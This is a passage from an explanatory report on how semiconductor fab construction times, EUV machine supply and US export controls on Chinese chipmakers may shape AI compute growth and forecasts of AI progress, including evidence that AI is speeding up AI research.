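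Total demand could exceed the ceiling. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year, and Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year for data centres in space. Patel guesses that Anthropic and Google each need about as much as Altman. These add up to roughly 256 gigawatts a year, which is more than the whole ceiling at 75 wafers an hour and two and a half times what half the machines would allow. A company that cannot get enough chips can still complete its largest training run, but it will have fewer left for experiments and serving customers.

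The total supply of AI computing power is already growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The supply grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, but the number of EUV machines is set to grow by only about 25% a year through 2028. The rest of the growth must come from better chips, faster machines and a larger share of wafers for AI, and that share can't keep growing once AI uses most of the wafers.

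Training runs can grow by using a larger share of the available AI chips, but only up to a limit. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 on chips that drew 27 megawatts, about 1% of the 3 gigawatts of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023. The run Epoch AI projected for 2030 would take 6 of the 30 gigawatts it then expected in the United States, or 20%. The share can't keep rising twentyfold every six years. Epoch assumes that a single developer holds 10–40% of the world's AI chips and can use about 80% of its own for training. Once a run uses all of those, later runs can grow only as fast as the developer's supply of chips, unless the developer trains for longer or gets more out of each chip.

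## What construction time does to forecasts of AI progress

If a chipmaker decides in December 2026 to build a leading-edge fab, a model trained on that fab's chips is unlikely to appear before mid-2029. Some prominent forecasters expect AI to take over programming, or even AI research, before then, so their forecasts depend on chips from fabs that are already running or close to it. Construction time matters much more for forecasts that put these milestones in the 2030s.

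### From a decision in December 2026 to a trained model

A Taiwanese fab would make its first wafers in July 2028 at Exyte's average of 19 months, and an American one in February 2030 at 38 months. The Taiwanese figure probably leaves out tool installation and qualification, so the table also includes a case that adds a year for them.

Making and installing the chips takes roughly six months more. AI developers don't publish a standard time for training and testing a model, so the six months given for that in the table is an assumption.

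| Stage | Taiwan, 19 months | Taiwan, 31 months | United States, 38 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wafers start | July 2028 | July 2029 | February 2030 |
| First chips run in a data centre | January 2029 | January 2030 | August 2030 |
| First model trained on them | July 2029 | July 2030 | February 2031 |

Each fab's first chips will be a small part of its eventual output. If ramping up takes one to two years, as Wei estimates, the Taiwanese fab will reach full output between mid-2029 and mid-2031, and the American fab between early 2031 and early 2032.

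### Which forecasts depend on new fabs

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. It forecasts when companies will have an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) puts Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone at mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's at mid-2030.

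*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reports slightly shorter timelines and a new method, which estimates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extrapolates from there. Kokotajlo's median was a twofold speed-up, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and he expected an automated coder at about 20-fold. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. But he also took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for the current speed-up, and starting there moves the date to spring 2030. Uncertainty about the current speed-up alone shifts the forecast by about two years, more than the gap between Taiwanese and American construction times.

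The group's newest forecast is much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

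Other forecasters expect general AI later. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among forecasters with strong records. Both medians assume that such AI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition under which the AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

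The next table shows, for each date, the latest month in which a company could have decided to build a fab that would contribute at all by then. That month is the date minus the construction times above and a further year for making chips, installing them and training a model.

| Forecast | Date | Latest decision, Taiwan | Latest decision, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues, November) | end of 2027 | May 2024 to May 2025 | October 2023 |
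| Automated coder (Kokotajlo, April) | mid-2028 | November 2024 to November 2025 | April 2024 |
| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus) | August 2028 | January 2025 to January 2026 | June 2024 |
| Automated coder (Lifland, April) | mid-2030 | November 2026 to November 2027 | April 2026 |
| "First general AI system" (Metaculus) | October 2032 | March 2029 to March 2030 | August 2028 |
| General AI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2047 and 2050 | 2040s | 2040s |

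A forecast for 2027 therefore depends entirely on fabs already making wafers. By mid-2028, the first of TSMC's two new 3 nm fabs in Tainan could contribute a little, but the second Arizona fab will probably open slightly too late. For mid-2030, the fabs now under construction matter, including TSMC's 1.4 nm fab in Taichung and its third fab in Arizona. A fab that a company decides to build now could help by then only if it is in Taiwan. The Metaculus date of October 2032 is the first that leaves time for American fabs nobody has yet decided to build.

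A median doesn't show the slower outcomes, in which new fabs matter more. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His estimate leaves a 40% chance that it arrives after January 2030, late enough for fabs that companies decide to build in 2027 to contribute.

However, adding a fab delay on top of these forecasts would be a mistake. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its projections already assume slower compute growth in later years. Since August, its forecasts have also assumed that progress goes as fast as technically feasible.

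### How compute growth drives time horizons

To estimate how much slower chip supply would delay AI, a forecaster needs a formula that connects compute with capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer one. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Their model has two equations. The first is

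*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

where *Y* is the time horizon at 50% success, *C* is the compute used to train the model and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms double *A*, a company gets the same result as it would from twice the chips. The product *A* × *C* is known as effective compute, and *F* is whatever function turns it into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

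d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the compute for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists use equations of this form to model research in general, usually with researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use only compute because they assume that a shortage of experiments limits progress more than a shortage of people.

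Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. If experimental compute grows quickly, this ratio rises and algorithms improve faster. Better algorithms then raise *A*^β, which slows further improvement. The growth rate settles when *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, and algorithms then grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that when the growth of experimental compute changes, the growth rate of algorithms moves halfway to its new steady value in only months.

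The growth rate of the time horizon is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms, multiplied by a number that can be called γ. This is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and the equations combine into

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

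From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which is possible in this model only if γ stayed constant too. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would also halve the growth of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, ten times more training compute and unchanged algorithms would almost triple the time horizon. Ten times more compute for both training and experiments would eventually make it nearly eight times as long. The second result roughly fits OpenAI's record, in which compute and time horizons grew at almost the same rate.

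### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant and the algorithms stay the same, time horizon plotted against training compute should be a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are suitable for this test because each family includes models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

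A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The line flattened a little for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they come from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. It also can't distinguish their model from others in which γ is constant. Their central estimate of algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year, close to an earlier independent estimate, but the 95% range runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

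Some of the flattening may be real. A version of the model that let γ fall as compute rose fitted slightly better and predicted longer delays from a compute slowdown, with one-week tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. If each increase in compute brings less progress than the one before, the main forecast understates the delay.

### A four-year delay, or seven

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and data from Epoch AI. They combined this with OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep rising at the historical rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029–2030 pace. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then slows.

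If compute growth slows, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate on the same tasks comes seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because AI reaches 80% success later than 50%, so more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth slows. Harder milestones have longer delays for the same reason.

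Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, takes about 3.4 doublings, which is 13.5 months at one doubling every four months. If compute growth halves at the start, each doubling takes eight months and the total is 27 months. If it halves only after a year, three doublings have already happened and the delay is about six weeks.

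### What late fabs would cost

The model uses a company's spending as its input and leaves fabs out. It probably overstates how much compute a company can buy during a chip shortage, because shortages raise prices, as the memory shortage did in 2026. Whitfill and colleagues also released a web tool that lets users enter a path for compute over time, which avoids the problem if the user has an estimate of chip supply.

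The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much late fabs would slow the growth of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year. If wafer output grows by 25% a year, it accounts for a little under a quarter of that growth, measured in doublings.

If every new fab in the world opened nine months late, roughly the extra time an American fab seems to take, wafer output would be about 15% lower than planned. AI compute would take about two months to catch up, so the time-horizon milestones would come about two months late. The actual delay from building in the United States is smaller, because most new fabs are still in Taiwan.

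Late fabs delay AI milestones more once other sources of compute growth run out. If chips stopped improving and AI already used nearly every advanced wafer, compute could grow only as fast as wafer output, and fabs that opened nine months late would delay the milestones by the full nine months. Chips will probably keep improving, so the delay should be shorter.

### Which inputs have aged

Whitfill and colleagues started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. By April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half, according to the AI Futures Project. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in January she had predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That measurement was very uncertain (95% range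 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR has few tasks that long and the best models complete nearly all the shorter ones.

OpenAI has also raised its compute plans. Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week by 2030 would cost about $2.6 trillion a year at Patel's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, so it is more an ambition than a spending plan. Even a much smaller increase would postpone the slowdown that the forecast places around 2028 and shorten the resulting delays.

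The faster doubling is a problem for the model as well as for its inputs. A fall in doubling time from seven months to four means time horizons grow 75% faster. If their growth rate is proportional to that of research compute, research compute should also have grown 75% faster. If it didn't, something else has been speeding up progress, and the obvious candidate is AI that helps with its own development.

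### Can software progress outrun hardware?

The main objection to any forecast based on chip supply is that AI could improve AI software so quickly that hardware hardly matters. Researchers call the extreme case a software-only singularity, in which each improvement speeds up the next without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, because their main equations omit both human and AI labour. They say the model holds only until such a process begins.

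The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain.

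According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. That contradicts a simple reading of Whitfill's formula, in which a company's rate of progress doubles only if its compute growth rate doubles.

Lifland and colleagues treat the METR report as the biggest reason for their new forecast. They read it as showing a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which the fastest version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance. Several simple extrapolations predict a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it seems, because some use the same METR estimate and others rely on Anthropic's figures about itself.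 The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also expects fast progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its mind several times during the study and isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the details would help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and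 evidence of fast progress could help it do so.

Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in ordinary work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast by comparison.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real work tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, but the gap is too large for that to explain. He also finds that the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from the benchmark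 trend.

If Naam is right, AI performance on real research tasks is about five doublings behind performance on benchmarks. Closing that gap would take 20 months at one doubling every four months, or 40 months if compute growth halves. A milestone that benchmarks suggest for early 2028 would then come in late 2029 at the earliest, or in 2031 with slower compute growth. Fabs that are now under construction or not yet begun would supply some of the chips used to reach it.

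### Experiments also need compute

Chips could still play a large role despite METR's finding about training compute, because researchers also use them for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. Once he counts this extra compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

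One formula Tadepalli uses, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes 46% faster. Its speed doubles only if research compute doubles too. Without more compute, effective labour would have to grow 2.6-fold to make progress 1.7 times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. With unchanged compute, that would make progress almost four times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range and supports METR's view that the polls are very weak evidence.

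Tadepalli's argument also has a limit, since Anthropic bought the extra compute partly because AI made compute more useful. But progress would have been slower if Anthropic had been unable to buy it, which is what matters for the effect of chip supply.

The size of that effect depends on how far labour can replace experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, labour can replace them without limit, so enough AI researchers could make up for any shortage of chips. Whitfill's main equation doesn't allow any replacement. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, whose number has grown about 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI, and find that halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. The slowdown is smaller still if AI does a lot of the research. If effective labour grew tenfold a year and research compute fivefold, the same equation would give a slowdown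 of about 30%. Slower chip supply would still slow progress considerably, but AI would be advancing much faster to begin with.

Labour can't fully replace chips in practice, because AI systems that do research run on chips themselves. Some experiments also require a large training run, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the training that software improvements need before they take effect, which somewhat slowed the progress it forecasts after an automated coder. The model left out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production. Halstead thinks that including this would make it quite unlikely that getting from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts takes five years or more.

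Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a condition for when progress starts to feed on itself. He defines a number

R = χ × *a* ÷ σ

in which *a* is how much better AI raises the productivity of research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. If it is below 1, the effect fades.

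In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more compute makes progress faster but doesn't change R, so a chip shortage would slow a self-amplifying process without stopping it. However, he lists the capacity to run experiments among the limits that can reduce χ, so a severe shortage might push R below 1 and stop the self-amplification. In his model, an improvement can also grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle, however much compute a company has. If R is 2 and a new generation takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months. Burtsev doesn't estimate R for any real company, so his model doesn't settle the dispute.

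AI probably accounts for a real part of Anthropic's recent acceleration, because training compute can't explain it and both METR and Tadepalli attribute some of it to AI. But METR also found that AI mostly assists human researchers and seldom works alone. A software-only singularity would require much more than that, and nobody has yet shown that it could continue without a growing supply of chips for experiments.

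### Moving chips from customers to research

AI companies can also get more research compute without new chips by moving some of their existing chips from serving customers to research. Suppose a company uses half its chips for customers and half for research. If it moves half of the customer chips to research, its research compute rises by 50%. At the current growth of total AI compute, 2.6-fold a year, that equals about five months of growth. If it stopped serving customers completely, its research compute would double, which equals almost nine months of growth. That is about how much longer it takes to build a fab in the United States than in Taiwan.

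A company can also move research chips from experiments to training. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues follow an Epoch AI estimate and assume that training takes about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute and experiments take most of the rest. If OpenAI doubled the training share to a fifth, their equations imply a time horizon about 37% longer at first. Slower algorithmic progress would later reduce the gain to about 30%. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that gain equals only six weeks of progress, and researchers would have fewer chips to test ideas.

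Outsiders can't easily see when a developer moves chips from serving customers to AI research. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's proposal that developers track how much compute they devote to AI research. If companies published those figures, forecasters could tell whether faster progress came from new chips or reassigned ones.

Moving chips from products to research is also expensive, because the company loses revenue it needs to order more chips. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release, according to the AI Futures Project. A company might accept losing such revenue if it believed that AI would soon do most of its research. Once it had moved all its chips, its research compute could grow only as fast as fabs and packaging plants supplied new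 ones.

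## Export controls: Huawei, TSMC and the fabs China can build for itself

Governments can also decide which companies receive the chips that fabs produce. Since 2020 the United States has barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones, telecoms equipment and AI accelerators. American law applied to these chips because TSMC's fabs use American machines, even though TSMC made the chips in Taiwan and could send them to China without shipping them through the United States.

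### How American law reaches a fab in Taiwan

An export control is a law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the American system. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply.

That still left TSMC free to supply Huawei. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule”*, a foreign-made product generally fell outside the rules if less than 25% of it was controlled American content. A Taiwanese chip easily met this test because it contained few American parts, even though American machines helped make it.

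In May 2020 BIS closed the gap by widening the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule now covered chips that a foreign fab made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. The law firm Paul Hastings concluded that no foundry using such equipment could supply these chips without a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. Every leading-edge fab uses American machines, so the United States didn't need Taiwan's consent.

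Huawei could still buy finished chips that other companies had designed. In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to those chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*. In mid-September TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei, which had been its second-largest customer.

In October 2022 BIS moved from controlling one company to controlling a type of product. It required a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance if the chip was made with American technology, anywhere in the world. A year later it added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, so that foundries would need a licence to make chips for them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*). But listing companies by name doesn't stop an unlisted customer from ordering chips on a listed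 company's behalf.

### How TSMC's dies still reached Huawei

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI accelerators, the Ascend 910B, and found a die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

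Two months later the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that government officials believed TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so Huawei had enough for about a million accelerators before packaging losses.

An order for 2 million dies would not have stood out at TSMC. About 80 dies of the 910B's size fit on a wafer, so if 80% of them worked, the order would take roughly 30,000 wafers. That is less than 1% of what TSMC now ships in a quarter.

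TSMC also had limited means of checking what the dies were for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes several ways a customer could mislead a foundry. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but some chips with fewer transistors still exceeded the performance limit. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes prevented the foundry from studying the design file, and even with the file, the foundry could have trouble working out how fast the chip would run.

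### The foundry due-diligence rule

The January 2025 rule therefore relies on facts that manufacturers can check for themselves. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can get the transistor count from the company that packages the chip. The foundry must presume that any logic chip made on a 16 nm or finer process is a controlled AI chip.

A foundry could overcome this presumption in three ways. The chip's designer could be on a BIS list of approved designers. The foundry could package the chip itself, outside China, and confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or a packaging company on a second BIS list could confirm that count. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent company, and 24 packaging companies, including TSMC and Amkor. Companies with a Chinese parent cannot join either list.

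Designers from Taiwan and many other countries could also qualify without prior approval if they agreed to give the foundry information about themselves. Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS this information and the name and quantity of each controlled chip it has sold to these newer customers. It must also look for warning signs, such as a shipping agent named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much.

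The rule still let a Chinese designer use TSMC if the foundry or an approved packaging company vouched for the transistor count. A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, removes both options for designers based in China or with a Chinese parent, and for those from many other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says these designers must now generally be on the approved or authorized list. Chinese companies can't be listed, so any chip they order from TSMC on a 16 nm or finer process appears to need a licence, possibly even a phone processor.

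If the November rule had applied earlier, TSMC would have needed a licence to serve Sophgo, regardless of what Sophgo said about its chip. But a front company with hidden Chinese owners and an address in a trusted country could still avoid this requirement.

### Tracing finished chips

BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make controlled chips. After leaving the factory, the chips pass through server makers, distributors and data centre operators in many countries, and an exporter must rely on what each buyer says about the next one.

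Governments need extensive controls to track advanced AI chips. The November rule requires a licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Data centres owned by American companies are exempt if their suppliers report each month.

The rule also covers chips outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800 and a Blackwell B200 about 36,000, so the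 limit is about 760 H200s or 333 B200s. Both are small numbers for a modern data centre, and linked sites count together.

Operators must find out who owns their customers, and they need permission if they later start serving Chinese companies above the limit. Those that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to require this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency used to say that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also asked Congress for a new law on remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one. A foreign operator could challenge the rule on those grounds. Foundries have a weaker case because they make a physical product with American machines.

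Neither kind of control necessarily reduces the world's supply of AI computing while chips are scarce. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data centre revenue in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. Nvidia has an interest in reassuring investors, but the shortages of memory and 3 nm wafers make her claim plausible.

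### Who has to agree

| Control | Governments whose cooperation it needs | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | United States; China can also refuse imports | H200 exports possible under licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping; no Blackwell or Rubin |
| Foundry services | United States by law; Taiwan in practice | Presumption against advanced chips since January 2025, stricter since November 2026 |
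| Manufacturing equipment | United States, Netherlands and Japan | No EUV machines; licences for some older types; stricter law before Congress |

The United States can impose the first two controls alone, though Taiwan's help still matters for foundry services because its officials can investigate companies on the island. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, on its own list of restricted buyers. The United States can't impose the equipment controls alone because ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron, another major toolmaker, is Japanese.

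Policy on finished chips has changed most often. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms on which Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip two generations older than Rubin. Shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers. A laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment, and the exporter had to certify that the sales would not take foundry capacity away from American buyers. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

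The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but China discouraged them from ordering. In July 2026 a US official called H200 sales to China "minimal". Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Kress said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. The week before, Nvidia had replaced Jensen Huang, its longtime chief executive and the leading advocate of these sales.

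China's own restrictions had already kept most of the chips out. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the quarter's sales. Nvidia may have recorded only some of them as sales, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. If the figure is right, the idle chips contain as much high-bandwidth memory as about 290,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s, while memory is in short supply everywhere.

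### The MATCH Act

The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China. In 2023 it began requiring licences for the most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. But Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to repair and update tools in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, whereas American companies are not, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

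The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill, would close this gap. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main parts. One would ban sales to anyone in China of immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water. The other would restrict equipment, spare parts and servicing for all fabs of five named Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC. Supporters say this would stop those companies from buying tools for an older fab and moving them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

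The bill gives allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. After that, the United States would apply its own restrictions to foreign toolmakers through the foreign direct product rule. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the Netherlands and Japan would have until the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension.

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, in June 2026 (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*), but it still opposes the bill. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to make sure the bill would not pass (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The bill's backers want Congress to attach it to the annual defence bill, which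 almost always passes. Congress had not decided by early December.

### What Chinese fabs can make without EUV

DUV machines need extra passes to make a 7 nm chip, and each pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) gives an industry estimate that about 40% of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many wafers for the same number of working chips, and each wafer needs more machine time.

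Chinese companies have bought many DUV machines to make up for this. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 of these machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Most of China's output, though, is still older chips for cars, appliances and phones. With more machines, the fabs can process more wafers, but they can't make transistors much smaller. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with these tools.

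In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its AI chips. The plan counted dies Huawei already had in stock, so new production could be smaller. Making all 1.6 million would take about 50,000 wafers, if the dies are about the size of those in the 910B and 40% of them work. The four largest American designers used roughly 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, most of them on better processes.

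Memory may limit Huawei more than wafers do. Huawei's 910C accelerator needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 accelerators. The 7 million stacks that Samsung is thought to have shipped to China in December 2024 would be enough for 875,000 more, but they are a one-time supply that Huawei shares with other Chinese companies.

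Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He supports stricter controls, and his estimate leaves out China's other chip designers. Even if Huawei produced three times his estimate for 2026, it would reach only about 12% of Nvidia's output.

China's progress on its own lithography is harder to judge because much of the work is secret. The most advanced Chinese-made DUV machine, from Shanghai's SMEE, has no confirmed use in production. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

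Even after a prototype EUV machine produces a working chip, it can take many years to fill a fab with reliable machines. ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production. China can learn from ASML's experience and hire its former engineers, but it still has to develop mirrors as precise as those from Zeiss and then equip and ramp up a fab. Large-scale Chinese EUV production therefore looks unlikely before the early 2030s.

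### How long equipment controls take to work

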